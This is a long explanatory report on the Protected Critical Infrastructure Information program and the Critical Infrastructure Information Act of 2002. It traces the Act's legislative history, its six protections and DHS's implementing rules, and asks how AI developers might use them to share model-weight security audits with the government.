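# The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program and the security disclosures of AI companies

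## What an AI company risks when it tells the government about its security

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program lets companies give US federal officials sensitive information about the security of critical infrastructure, in return for legal limits on what anyone may do with it. Critical infrastructure means the systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on US security, the economy, or public health or safety. The program is based on the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 (the CII Act), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs it. The companies that build the most capable AI models now hold security information that they might want to share under these limits, but it is not obvious that the program covers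 them.

A company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, might commission a security audit in which outside testers try to steal one. The testers might find that an automated account left over from an old maintenance job still has standing access to the servers that hold the model, and that the computing cluster around those servers allows traffic out to the internet. An intruder who took over the account could then copy the model. The company can fix this flaw itself, but it can't find out alone whether a foreign intelligence service has already exploited it, or what such a service would try next. Someone in the government may know, but to ask a useful question, the company would have to show officials the audit.

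The company is invented, but its weaknesses are common. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a hardening campaign that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began in April 2026. Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic explained that its exposure had been growing faster than its defenses, partly because its Mythos model had become capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

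### Weights, and information about how well a company guards them

The testers reached the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. Training is long and expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware without repeating it. RAND, a US research organization, wrote in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that stealing them would give an attacker direct access to the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because they are the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

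Someone who steals a model's weights also leaves behind many of its safeguards, such as classifiers outside the model that block dangerous requests and answers. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's generally available Fable 5 and its invitation-only Mythos 5 have identical weights, but the classifiers around Fable 5 block more. If so, someone who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5.

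In distillation, a rival collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them, which yields an imitation, whereas stealing the weights yields the model itself. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were distilling US frontier models. One of the trends Anthropic named in its August report is that theft becomes more attractive as tighter customer checks and defenses against distillation make the other routes harder.

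Weight-security information is information about how well a developer guards its model weights, such as audits, known weaknesses and records of intrusion. Nobody can run a model from it, but it can show an attacker how to reach the weights, so developers treat it as sensitive. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic listed ten controls, including two-party approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify the six.

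Records of break-ins belong here too, including those in which the intruders did not get model weights. In April 2026 contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models. They could access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks but did not get any weights. In September researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. A detailed account of either break-in would interest attackers about as much as defenders.

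### Why the government might be able to help

RAND's framework grades a developer's defenses on five levels. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes level 1 as defense against amateurs, level 3 as defense against crime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as what a company needs when it is a nation-state's priority target. According to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic described similar limits in its August report, which excluded sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together previously unknown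 software flaws, from the scope of its protections. The company added that no frontier developer currently meets the standard of defending against these attackers.

Intelligence agencies spend their time studying the attackers that a developer is least able to stop. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has argued that the government can usefully offer intelligence about threats and its long experience of running facilities at various levels of security. Agencies will withhold any intelligence that would expose classified sources or methods, but they can still share their security practices. According to CSET, even developing the option to secure some model weights against states could take years, because it is hard to protect a model while large numbers of untrusted users are using it.

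An AI company may need government help to reach the highest security levels. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect research know-how, which is harder to contain than weights because it is also in documents, conversations and people's heads. They found that levels 4 and 5 could require isolated facilities with shielding against stray electronic emissions, as well as staff vetting to government standards, and that some of these measures might be impossible without government support. Their levels for know-how build on RAND's levels for weights, so a developer seeking the highest levels for weights would probably face some of the same obstacles.

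None of this strictly requires the company to hand over its audit. The September warning about distillation reached every developer, whatever each had disclosed. But a warning written for every developer can offer only general advice. An analyst may know that a certain foreign group often takes over forgotten automated accounts, but can't connect that to this company without knowing that it had such an account with access to the model weights. And someone reading a public risk report with the caveats blacked out can't tell which controls need strengthening.

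### Four ways the disclosure could go wrong

The company's lawyers would probably start with the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone obtain federal agency records without giving a reason, unless an exemption applies. The audit becomes a federal record once it is in an agency's files, so a journalist, a competitor, or someone secretly acting for the service the company is worried about could request it.

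Disclosure can also hurt the company in civil litigation. Suppose that a thief takes the weights and that customers, investors or the victims of a later attack sue, claiming that the company was careless. In discovery, the stage of a civil suit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders, the plaintiffs would want the audit because it proves that the company knew of the weakness. They could demand the company's own copy whether or not the government had one, but disclosure adds a dated record that the company thought the weakness serious enough to report, along with whatever its staff wrote to officials to explain it. If lawyers commissioned the audit and attorney-client privilege covers it, most federal appeals courts would also hold that voluntarily giving it to an agency waives the privilege against everyone else.

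A regulator might use the audit too. The agency that receives it could open an investigation, pass the audit to another agency that will, or cite it as grounds for a new rule. The company has some reason to think officials would be receptive. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said in December 2026 that the AI companies had plenty of room to improve their security and "should frankly be required to" do so. She may well be right, but a company that reads her remark will notice that a candid audit is good evidence for imposing such a requirement.

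Last, the audit might leak. A careless or disgruntled official could release it, or an intruder could take it from the agency's network, without anyone filing a request or a lawsuit. The federal government has failed to protect sensitive records before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken the background-investigation records of about 21.5 million people. For this document, a leak may be the worst of the four outcomes, since it could give attackers directions to the hole before the company had finished closing it.

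Each of these could also embarrass the company. CSET observed that companies may withhold information for competitive or reputational reasons, though it was writing about capabilities and harmful incidents, not audits.

### What ordinary law already protects

Two of FOIA's nine exemptions matter here. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company and that is "privileged or confidential". For decades, the difficulty was defining "confidential". In 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that business information was confidential only if releasing it would probably impair the government's ability to get such information in future or cause "substantial harm" to the supplier's competitive position. Other courts adopted versions of that test. In 1992 the Washington court declined to apply it to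 information that companies had given voluntarily, and asked only whether the supplier would customarily keep such information from the public.

The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating store took in from food stamps each year. The department refused, and the newspaper sued. After a trial, the district court found that disclosure might cause the stores some competitive harm but not substantial harm, and ordered the department to release the figures. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the harm requirement appeared nowhere in the statute. He held that information is confidential at least where it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the owner has provided it to the government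 "under an assurance of privacy". Five other justices joined the opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019). The dissenters would have required proof of some harm, though not necessarily substantial or competitive harm.

The audit should do well under this test. A company's study of how thieves could take its most valuable asset is commercial information on any natural reading, and developers plainly keep such studies private. But a company can no longer call information confidential once it has published it in a public risk report. The government had long promised to keep the grocers' figures private, so the Court did not decide whether information loses its protection when a company hands it over without such a promise. A careful company would therefore get the promise in writing before sharing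 its audit.

Of the four fears, release under FOIA is the one that ordinary law handles best, but even there the protection is weaker than it looks. An exemption lifts the agency's duty to disclose but does not by itself forbid disclosure. The newspaper argued in the Supreme Court that a win for the grocers would merely restore the department's discretion to withhold the data. Gorsuch answered that the government had stated unequivocally that it "will not disclose" the data, but that assurance lasts only as long as the agency keeps to it. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, narrows the discretion by forbidding federal employees to disclose trade secrets and much other confidential business information without legal authority. An agency also won't necessarily defend its withholding through every appeal. The Department of Agriculture lost at trial and chose not to appeal. It alerted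 the retailers, and their trade association had to enter the case and carry it through two more courts.

Exemption 4 does very little outside FOIA. It doesn't limit a plaintiff in a civil suit, who can request the audit under the rules of court procedure. A judge can issue a protective order restricting who sees the audit, but the plaintiff's lawyers will normally still see it and can build their case on it. Regulators don't need to request an audit their agency already has, and Exemption 4 doesn't restrict what officials do with documents they hold. It doesn't bind the states either, so if DHS shared the audit with state officials, their state's public-records law would govern their copy. The exemption also sets no rules on storage, training or access to prevent leaks.

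Exemption 3 instead covers records that another statute shields, provided that the statute either leaves the agency no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding or names particular types of material to withhold. A statute passed after October 2009 must also cite the exemption expressly. Disputes under Exemption 3 are about whether the record falls within the other statute, not whether it is commercial or confidential or who promised what. Congress can also use that statute to restrict lawsuits, regulators and careless officials, which FOIA does not do.

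The CII Act is a statute of this kind, and CISA carries it out through the PCII program. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, information that qualifies is exempt from FOIA and from similar state and local laws. Nobody may use it directly in civil litigation or as the basis for regulatory action. Only trained government staff and contractors with homeland security duties and a need to know may see it, and federal employees who intentionally mishandle it face criminal and civil penalties. On paper these protections answer all four fears, although much may depend on how the word "directly" is interpreted. CISA's *PCII Program at a Glance* lists the conditions for protection. The information must relate to the security of critical infrastructure, the company must submit it voluntarily and not in place of something a regulator requires, and it must not be customarily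 public. An AI developer's audit of its own servers easily meets the last condition. The company's decision to send it should depend on whether it meets the others, and whether the protections would hold up once a plaintiff or a regulator had a strong reason to test them.

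## The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 and the debate that produced it

Congress wrote the CII Act with power companies, banks and telephone networks in mind, after six years of argument about how to get them to share information with the government. In 1996 President Clinton appointed a commission to study the weaknesses of such systems, most of which belong to private companies. The commission reported in October 1997 that companies and agencies needed to pool what they knew, because an analyst who hears of only one incident can't tell whether it is part of a larger attack. It also found that both were reluctant to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*, companies feared bad publicity, competitors, investigations and lawsuits, while the government feared exposing its intelligence work.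 As one remedy, the commission briefly discussed a new law that would exempt shared information from disclosure under FOIA's Exemption 3.

Clinton responded in May 1998 with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which told officials to encourage the private sector to set up a center for sharing and analyzing reports of threats. The directive did not mention FOIA, but it ordered studies of liability, laws that discouraged sharing, and ways to better protect trade secrets and other confidential material. His administration never took a formal position on whether FOIA needed changing.

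Several industries formed their own centers and signed agreements with the government. But in April 2001, the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that little or no information was formally flowing from companies to the government. The director of the National Infrastructure Protection Center, the FBI unit that was supposed to receive the information, partly attributed this to uncertainty about FOIA. The auditors found another cause: companies and officials had not agreed on what information the government needed, a problem that no change to FOIA would fix.

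A survey that the FBI helped run also suggests that FOIA was only part of the problem. In spring 2002, 90% of respondents had detected a security breach in the past year and 34% had reported one to law enforcement, up from 16% in 1996. Those who did not report breaches mainly feared bad publicity and competitors who might exploit the news. An arrest or a leak could lead to both, as could a FOIA release.

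### The bills before and after September 11

The first bills dealt only with cybersecurity. In 2000, Representatives Tom Davis and James Moran and Senator Jon Kyl proposed to exempt cybersecurity information that companies voluntarily gave the government from FOIA, and to keep it out of civil lawsuits. Neither chamber's bill got out of committee. Davis tried again in July 2001.

Senator Robert Bennett of Utah, working with Kyl, wanted a broader bill. He had earlier co-sponsored a law that let companies share information about the Y2K bug, which threatened to crash older computers at the start of 2000, and he wanted them to share information about attacks just as openly. He began working on the new bill before September 11, 2001, and introduced it as S. 1456 on September 24. Bennett said in the Congressional Record's *Critical Infrastructure Information Security Act* (2001) that the bill aimed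 to minimize "a dangerous national security blind spot".

S. 1456, the U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Information Security Act of 2001* (2001), covered physical as well as computer systems. A company could send its information to any of thirteen departments and other federal bodies, including Justice, Defense, Commerce and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The information would be exempt from disclosure under FOIA, and nobody could use it directly in a civil suit unless the company had submitted it in bad faith. The bill also gave companies an antitrust exemption for working together on security. An agency that received credible information about a threat to another company's systems would generally have to tell that company.

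Much of this wording survives in the CII Act, but the antitrust exemption and the duty to notify do not. Under the Act the government may issue warnings but doesn't have to, so a company that submits information in the hope of learning something in return has no legal claim to an answer.

### The hearing of May 2002

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs took up the bill on May 8, 2002, and printed the testimony as *Securing Our Infrastructure* (2003). Bennett argued that private companies owned about 85% of what he called the future battlefield, and that if FOIA covered their information, "we will not get it". He said that even Osama bin Laden could have found someone to file a request for him. He also argued that his opponents were defending access to documents that nobody would ever see, because without the bill a chief executive and a lawyer would agree to tell no one.

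Critics answered that FOIA already protected such documents. The ACLU's *Letter to Senators Lieberman and Thompson on Critical Infrastructure Information Security Act* (2002), sent to the committee's leaders in April, called the bill an unnecessary weakening of FOIA. The group had a point under the law as it then stood in Washington, D.C., because of the appeals court's 1992 ruling on information that companies give voluntarily. Ronald Dick, who ran the FBI's center, agreed that agencies could already protect the information, but he thought this hardly mattered if companies didn't believe it. He told the senators that if companies do not think the law is clear, "then by definition it is not clear".

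Industry had better reasons for doubt than Dick's remark suggests. The Congressional Research Service explained that an agency did not have to promise confidentiality when it accepted a document, and did not consider whether an exemption applied until somebody requested it. The agency might then decide without consulting the company. Most other appeals courts had not adopted the 1992 rule, and requesters can usually sue where they live. A company's lawyer could reasonably predict that a vulnerability report would stay secret, but could not guarantee it. Exemption 3 would remove the agency's discretion and most of this uncertainty.

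The Justice Department had almost the opposite worry. Route Fifty's *Critics balk at bill to hide companies' security data* (2002) reported that the department had joined advocacy groups in objecting to the bill. John Malcolm, one of its senior criminal lawyers, supported the FOIA exemption at the hearing but warned of a "document dump", in which a company in trouble gives its files to the government so that the government can't use them against it. He wanted prosecutors to be free to use anything a company submitted, and would have preferred the same freedom in civil enforcement. Bennett replied that any company that tried a document dump would only draw attention to itself. Malcolm pointed out that a judge would then have to work out why the company had sent the documents.

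Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains computer security staff, had the best evidence on whether the exemption would work, and it was discouraging. The banks' information-sharing center let members report anonymously, so neither FOIA nor a leak could expose them. Members still reported almost no data on attacks against them, except when a victim had hired the firm that ran the center to help with the attack and the firm therefore already knew. Paller agreed that secrecy was essential but concluded that the government would get attack data only by requiring it. His evidence concerned break-ins, which companies find especially embarrassing. He thought companies readily shared data on failed attacks, and he did not test whether they would share audits.

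### The leaking tank

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, testified for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. In her written testimony, *Critical Infrastructure Information* (Steinzor, 2002), she asked the senators to imagine a company with an old, leaky tank of highly toxic chemicals. Almost anyone at the plant can reach the tank's controls, and the company doesn't want to pay to move them or replace the tank. Someone in its legal department thinks of photographing the tank, writing a detailed report on this "vulnerable" infrastructure and sending it to the government's homeland security office. Later a safety inspector notices the tank and tries to fine the company. The two sides then argue in court about whether the information is protected, while nobody fixes the tank.

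Steinzor called S. 1456 "a breathtakingly comprehensive self-audit bill". For years companies had lobbied for "self-audit" laws, under which a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation escapes punishment. The Justice Department and the EPA had fought these laws because they reward a company for breaking the rules until the last minute and then confessing. Steinzor thought S. 1456 was worse in one respect, since a company wouldn't have to correct the violation. It could mark its own papers as critical infrastructure information, and no official would have to check whether the marking was justified.

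She wanted companies to be required to assess their weaknesses and fix them instead. She supported a separate bill that would have had the EPA regulate security at chemical plants and push them to store less toxic material. She wanted S. 1456 to exclude physical infrastructure entirely, and admitted that computers were outside her group's expertise. Even so, she asked how anyone would hold companies responsible for preventing cyberattacks if they could keep their response to known problems secret.

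Industry representatives told Congress that they had no wish to evade existing laws and favored a narrow exemption. They wanted assurance that information a company disclosed candidly would not be used against it, in court or by competitors. This answers the charge of bad motives but not Steinzor's objection that, as drafted, the exemption could also be used by a company with bad motives.

### A narrow Senate text and a broad House text

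In June 2002 President Bush proposed a new Department of Homeland Security. A single sentence in his draft exempted from FOIA any information about vulnerabilities that was provided voluntarily and held by the department. The House and Senate developed that sentence very differently.

After the hearing, Senate staff for Bennett and for the Democrats Patrick Leahy and Carl Levin negotiated a compromise. The Governmental Affairs Committee added it to S. 2452, the Senate's homeland security bill, in late July. Public interest groups cautiously accepted it because it did little more than write the 1992 court ruling into statute. Industry thought it workable but preferred the House version, in which a select committee had expanded Bush's sentence into a subtitle. On July 26 the House rejected two amendments, one to strike the subtitle and one to extend its protections beyond DHS to agencies that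 DHS designated or shared the information with.

| | Senate compromise | House text, now law |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A record about threats to critical infrastructure or its vulnerabilities | Information, under a long definition |
| When a submission is voluntary | DHS has no authority to require the record, and the company isn't using it to meet a legal duty or obtain a permit or other benefit | DHS has not exercised its authority to compel the information |
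| Use in civil suits | No restriction | No direct use without the company's consent |
| Officials who disclose it | No new criminal penalty | A fine, up to a year in prison, and loss of the job |
| Checking how it works | Congress's auditors report on use of the law | No report |

The compromise never reached the Senate floor. After the November elections, the Senate adopted large parts of the House bill, including the full text of its subtitle on critical infrastructure information. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, 2002. In *'Democracy Dies Behind Closed Doors'* (2003), Steinzor complained that the subtitle had hardly come up in the debate on a law of nearly 500 pages.

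The losing side kept trying to change the law. A bill in January 2003 revived the Senate text, and in March Leahy and Levin planned another that would have protected records rather than information and removed the limits on civil suits. Tom Ridge, Bush's choice to run the new department, told Levin at his confirmation hearing that nobody had meant to protect wrongdoers and promised to work with him to clarify the language, but Congress never clarified it.

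### What information the Act covers

The Act now occupies sections 671 to 674 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. It protects critical infrastructure information, or CII, which must be "not customarily in the public domain" and must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of a protected system. The 2002 definition has three branches:

- actual, potential or threatened attacks and interference, physical or by computer, that break the law, harm interstate commerce or threaten public health or safety;
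- the ability of the infrastructure or system to resist them, including vulnerability assessments, security tests and risk audits;
- past or planned operational problems and their solutions, such as repairs, insurance and recovery, so far as they relate to such interference.

In 2022 Congress moved this definition to section 650, a shared list of terms for the laws that govern CISA.

A security audit of critical infrastructure or a protected system plainly fits the second branch. The third branch alarmed Steinzor most, because she feared that a manufacturer could use it to hide the replacement of a polluting unit, since that is an operational decision about a plant. But her summary leaves out the branch's final condition, that the problem or solution counts only "to the extent it is related to such interference, compromise, or incapacitation". A company that installs a bigger boiler to make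 more electricity would struggle to meet that condition.

A protected system is any service, process, procedure, or physical or computer-based system that "directly or indirectly affects the viability of a facility of critical infrastructure". The definition expressly includes computers, networks, software and stored data. Steinzor joked in 2002 that a broken stove in the company cafeteria might qualify. The Act probably excludes the stove, because it requires an effect on a facility's viability, whereas S. 1456 required only an effect on the facility. But "indirectly" is still broad, and an AI developer's servers might qualify only because of that word, as a later section explains.

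The company must also submit the information to a "covered Federal agency", which means only the Department of Homeland Security. The statute does not protect an identical document that a company gives separately to the FBI or the Department of Commerce. Commerce, which now houses the office that tests frontier AI models, was among the thirteen bodies in S. 1456.

The submission must also be voluntary, meaning made without DHS's "exercise of legal authority to compel" it. The test is whether DHS has used that authority, not whether DHS or another agency could compel the submission. Steinzor predicted that companies would therefore race to submit documents before a subpoena arrived. The House committee said in its report that the subtitle would not protect information that health, safety or environmental laws require. *Homeland Security Act of 2002* (Stevens 2003), a clause-by-clause analysis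 for the Congressional Research Service, quotes that assurance, but it isn't in the definition, and a court might give it little weight.

The definition of "voluntary" contains two exclusions. The first applies only in suits under the securities laws, where a company can't claim protection for certain statements it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission or banking regulators, or for anything that accompanied an offer or sale of securities. The second applies in all cases. It excludes information that the company submitted, or that someone relied on, as a basis for a licensing or permitting decision, as well as information submitted during regulatory proceedings.

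Finally, the company has to request protection. A written submission must carry a marking, known as the express statement, to the effect that the company is giving the information voluntarily "in expectation of protection from disclosure" under the Act. If the company gives the information orally, it must follow up with a written statement within a reasonable period. Congress told DHS to set up procedures within 90 days for acknowledging, marking, storing and sharing what it received. It did not tell the department to check whether a submission deserved protection, which was Steinzor's complaint about the stamp. DHS added that check itself in the rules described in the next section.

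### The six protections

The six protections in section 673(a)(1)(A) to (F) cover the company's identity as well as the information. They have no end date, so they continue after the company has fixed the weakness.

Clause (A) is the FOIA exemption, and it leaves officials no discretion to release the information.

Clause (B) removes the rules on ex parte communications, which are private contacts between an interested party and an official who is deciding a case. In formal proceedings, agencies must normally put such contacts on the public record so that the other parties can respond. Without clause (B), DHS might have had to publish a company's warning about a weakness if the company had a case before the department at the time. Steinzor compared the clause to letting one side lobby a judge in secret. A related provision, section 673(b), exempts these communications from the law that requires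 federal advisory committees to meet in public.

Clause (C) bars federal, state and local authorities and third parties from using the information "directly" in a civil action without the company's written consent, if the company submitted the information in good faith. Congress did not define "directly" or "good faith".

The legislative history helps somewhat in interpreting "directly". Malcolm told the senators that the Davis bill barred both direct and indirect use, whereas Bennett's barred only direct use, and he welcomed the difference. On that understanding, a plaintiff could not show the submission to a jury but could follow up a lead from it. Steinzor expected judges to borrow from *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), which concerns witnesses whom the government forces to testify in return for a promise not to use their words against them. The comparison is awkward because *Kastigar*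 requires prosecutors to show that their evidence came from an independent source. That rules out indirect use as well, and Congress had just chosen not to adopt a bill that would have done the same.

She found a closer parallel in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), about a law that kept certain road-safety reports out of court. The Supreme Court read the law narrowly, as protecting information that an agency had compiled for the safety program but not information compiled for other reasons, such as a police report on an accident. If judges read clause (C) the same way, it might not protect an audit that a company had commissioned for its own purposes and only later decided to submit.

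It is also somewhat unclear whether clause (C) limits government enforcement. Stevens wrote that it doesn't apply to regulatory or enforcement actions. That may be right for proceedings inside an agency, but a suit for civil penalties in federal court is a civil action on any ordinary reading, and the clause expressly names federal authorities. Malcolm had objected to this language because it would restrict the government in civil enforcement.

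Clause (D) matters more to a company that fears regulators. Without written consent, no federal officer or employee may use or disclose the information except for "the purposes of this part". The clause omits the word "directly", so a regulator who learned of a flaw from a submission and then demanded the company's own records would arguably be using the submission, even if it never appeared in evidence. Senator Fred Thompson assumed at the hearing that the similar wording in S. 1456 would rule out environmental enforcement. The wording is harder to interpret in the CII Act, which, unlike S. 1456, has no section stating its purpose. The closest thing is the opening of section 673, which lists security, analysis, warning, recovery and, most vaguely, any "other informational purpose".

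Clause (E) applies when DHS shares the information with state and local governments. They can't release it under their own public-records laws, and they need the company's consent to pass it to anyone else. They may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate and prosecute crimes.

Under clause (F), submitting information does not waive any privilege or legal protection it already had, such as trade secret status. Stevens thought this might include attorney-client privilege. If so, a company could send DHS a privileged audit without losing the privilege, which an ordinary voluntary disclosure would usually waive.

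### Where the protections stop

Officials may use or disclose a submission to further a criminal investigation or prosecution. This exception was the Justice Department's firmest demand, and it isn't limited to crimes against the company. If a submitted audit shows that executives lied to federal investigators, DHS can send the audit to prosecutors.

DHS may also give the information to either house of Congress, a committee with jurisdiction, or the Government Accountability Office (called the General Accounting Office until 2004). The exception does not cover individual members, and Steinzor expected this to make it harder for them to help constituents. When Bush signed the law, he said he did not read the exception as requiring him to share anything. A company should still assume that a submission could reach a committee. The Act's criminal penalty would probably not deter a member from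 revealing it there, because Stevens thought a court was unlikely to apply the penalty to Congress, and the Constitution protects what members say in debate.

Section 673(c) is the most important limit for anyone who wants to sue or regulate a company. Under it, governments and private parties can still obtain the same information "in a manner not covered by subsection (a)" and use it in any way the law allows. Stevens took this to mean that an agency with its own power to demand the documents can still do so and use them in any action. Bennett had said much the same of S. 1456 at the hearing, where he denied wanting to block a legitimate subpoena in a civil suit.

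Steinzor was less sure. The Act protects "information", whereas FOIA covers records, so a company might argue that once it has told DHS about a flaw, every other document describing the flaw is protected too. That argument is weak, because section 673(c) would then have almost nothing left to preserve. The Act also moved closer to her position than S. 1456, whose equivalent clause preserved only the federal government's access, by adding state and local governments and "any third party". Her point that companies would litigate the question is harder to dismiss.

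Section 673(d) prevents a company from using a submission to satisfy another reporting duty. A company legally required to report a chemical spill to the EPA, for example, must still do so even if it has told DHS. At the hearing, Senator Joseph Lieberman, the committee's chairman, had raised the fear that companies would use the exemption as an excuse to withhold information that right-to-know laws make public. Malcolm thought that fear was exaggerated, and section 673(d) largely supports his view, although the agency that should have received the report still has to notice that it is missing.

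A company has little recourse if the government breaks the rules. Under section 674, the Act creates no private right of action, so a company can't sue under it for damages when an official leaks or misuses a submission. It might be able to challenge a planned release under general administrative law, but it would learn of a leak too late to prevent it.

### The penalty for officials, and whistleblowers

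The Act instead punishes federal officers and employees who knowingly disclose protected information without legal authority. They face a fine and up to a year in prison, and "shall be removed" from their jobs. The penalty doesn't cover accidental disclosure, and the provision doesn't mention state officials. Steinzor observed in 2003 that the Trade Secrets Act already carried a similar penalty and that the government had never prosecuted anyone under it. She expected the new penalty mainly to frighten civil servants out of speaking up in controversial cases.

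That raised a question about whistleblowers, such as a DHS employee who learns from a submission that a plant endangers the town around it. Federal law protects employees who reveal a serious danger to public safety unless another statute prohibits the disclosure, as the CII Act does. Stevens concluded that an employee who went to the press would have no protection, but that one who went to an inspector general, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel (which handles federal whistleblower complaints) probably would.

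Congress added a sentence to section 673(c) in 2012, when it strengthened the whistleblower laws. The permissible uses of independently obtained information now include protected whistleblower disclosures. An employee who learns of a danger on a site visit can therefore report it even if the company also described it in a submission. The change does not help an employee who learned of the danger only by reading the submission.

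Apart from this, later amendments have been minor. In 2015 Congress added cybersecurity risks and incidents to the matters that may be handled by information-sharing organizations, which can submit information on their members' behalf. In 2018, when it created CISA, Congress moved the Act from sections 131–134 of Title 6 to its present place. The notes in the U.S. Code record no change to the six protections since 2002 except the renaming of the General Accounting Office as the Government Accountability Office.

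### A limit on use is not immunity

The Act restricts what people may do with a particular submission, but it does not change the company's duties or its liability for breaching them. Steinzor and other critics often described it as giving companies immunity from civil liability. Immunity would protect a company from being held responsible whatever the evidence, and nothing in sections 671 to 674 does that.

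In Steinzor's story, the inspector saw the leaking tank, so the evidence is the inspector's own observation, and section 673(c) preserves the right to use it. The company can still be fined for the tank. Her scenario works better as a warning about delay, since the company's lawyers could spend months arguing that the inspector had relied on the report.

In 2003 Steinzor posed a harder hypothetical case. A software company discovers a flaw that could shut down power grids and reports it to DHS, but does not tell its customers. The flaw then blacks out a city for three days. An official gives the report to the electric utility by mistake, the utility sues, and the court dismisses the case because the software company is immune. Under the Act's wording, the court should not dismiss the case. The utility can't rely on the copy from DHS, but it can demand the company's own engineering records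 and question its engineers under oath, and the company has to pay damages if that evidence shows it was careless.

If the official had not made the mistake, though, the utility might never have learned that the software company knew of the flaw, and it could not have demanded records that it had no reason to think existed. A limit on use has much the same effect as immunity against a plaintiff in that position, or against a regulator with no inspectors on the site and no power to demand documents. How much the Act protects a company therefore depends on how easily its opponents can get the facts elsewhere.

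This protection is limited. If someone steals an AI developer's weights and the developer's customers sue, the customers can still seek the original audit from the developer, unless it is privileged, and question the people who wrote it. But they can't use the developer's submission to DHS as proof that it knew about the security weakness.

Steinzor expected years of litigation over these questions, with frightened judges tempted to read the protections broadly. She also thought companies might rarely use the Act, which she considered a better outcome. In her view, no witness at the hearing had shown convincingly that the government had expertise worth consulting, and a company that submitted information still risked a leak or official interference in its repairs. The obvious exception, she thought, was a company whose secret was about to come out anyway and which expected to be sued when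 it did.

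## How a submission becomes protected under the rules of 2004, 2006 and 2022

The PCII Program Office, now part of CISA, reviews companies' submissions to decide whether they meet the Act's requirements. Information that meets them becomes PCII. DHS itself added this check, which it calls validation.

The procedure is in part 29 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations. DHS issued an interim rule in February 2004 and a final rule in September 2006, and CISA made technical amendments in December 2022. The most important of these is the 2006 rule, in which DHS made protection easier to get and harder to lose, and read several of the Act's phrases more generously than their wording requires.

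### Submitting through another agency

The Act protects only information that a company submits to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which was awkward for companies that already had a trusted contact at another agency. In April 2003 DHS proposed letting companies send information to any federal agency, which would forward it to DHS. The interim rule, DHS's *Procedures for Handling Critical Infrastructure Information* (2004), reports 20 comments with concerns about the idea and three in favor. Some critics argued that DHS had no authority to extend the Act to information given to other agencies, and others expected more leaks and misuse. The Department of Justice (2004) called the issue a "difficult point". DHS dropped indirect submission temporarily but expected to bring it back.

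DHS addressed indirect submission in the final rule, published in the Federal Register on September 1, 2006, after receiving another 20 sets of comments on the question. Nine opposed indirect submission, six wanted clearer limits or checks, and five warned that a ban would interfere with their normal dealings with other agencies. DHS decided to use designees, who are federal employees outside the Program Office, possibly in another agency, to whom the program manager delegates some of the office's functions. The manager normally authorizes an agency's staff to accept submissions only if the agency has appointed a PCII officer, trained the necessary staff and put measures in place to follow the rule. The agency must also let the Program Office check its compliance at any time.

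A designee can accept a submission but usually can't validate it. Protection starts when the designee receives the document, however long the agency takes to forward it. The rule doesn't protect a document sent to an agency employee who isn't a designee, so a company that wants to submit through, say, the Department of Commerce should first find out whether anyone there is one.

### What else changed in 2006 and 2022

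The interim rule was stricter with companies in other ways. A company had to certify that it was volunteering the information and wasn't submitting it to avoid another legal duty. It also had to disclose whether any federal agency required the same information, and under what law. DHS could keep a rejected submission for use in law enforcement or national security. It could also share PCII with foreign governments after removing the source and any business secrets.

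In the final rule, DHS reduced the certification to contact details and a statement that the information is not customarily public. It promised to return or destroy submissions it rejected, and removed the provision on foreign governments. DHS can still send a foreign government a warning that conceals the source, or share PCII for a foreign criminal investigation if a federal law enforcement official coordinates the disclosure.

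Adams (2006), in *DHS Fails to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, complained that DHS officials had ignored the changes suggested by OMB Watch, a group that monitored federal information policy. OMB Watch accepted that some critical infrastructure information needed restrictions, but thought the final rule would let companies hide facts that the public needs for its health and safety.

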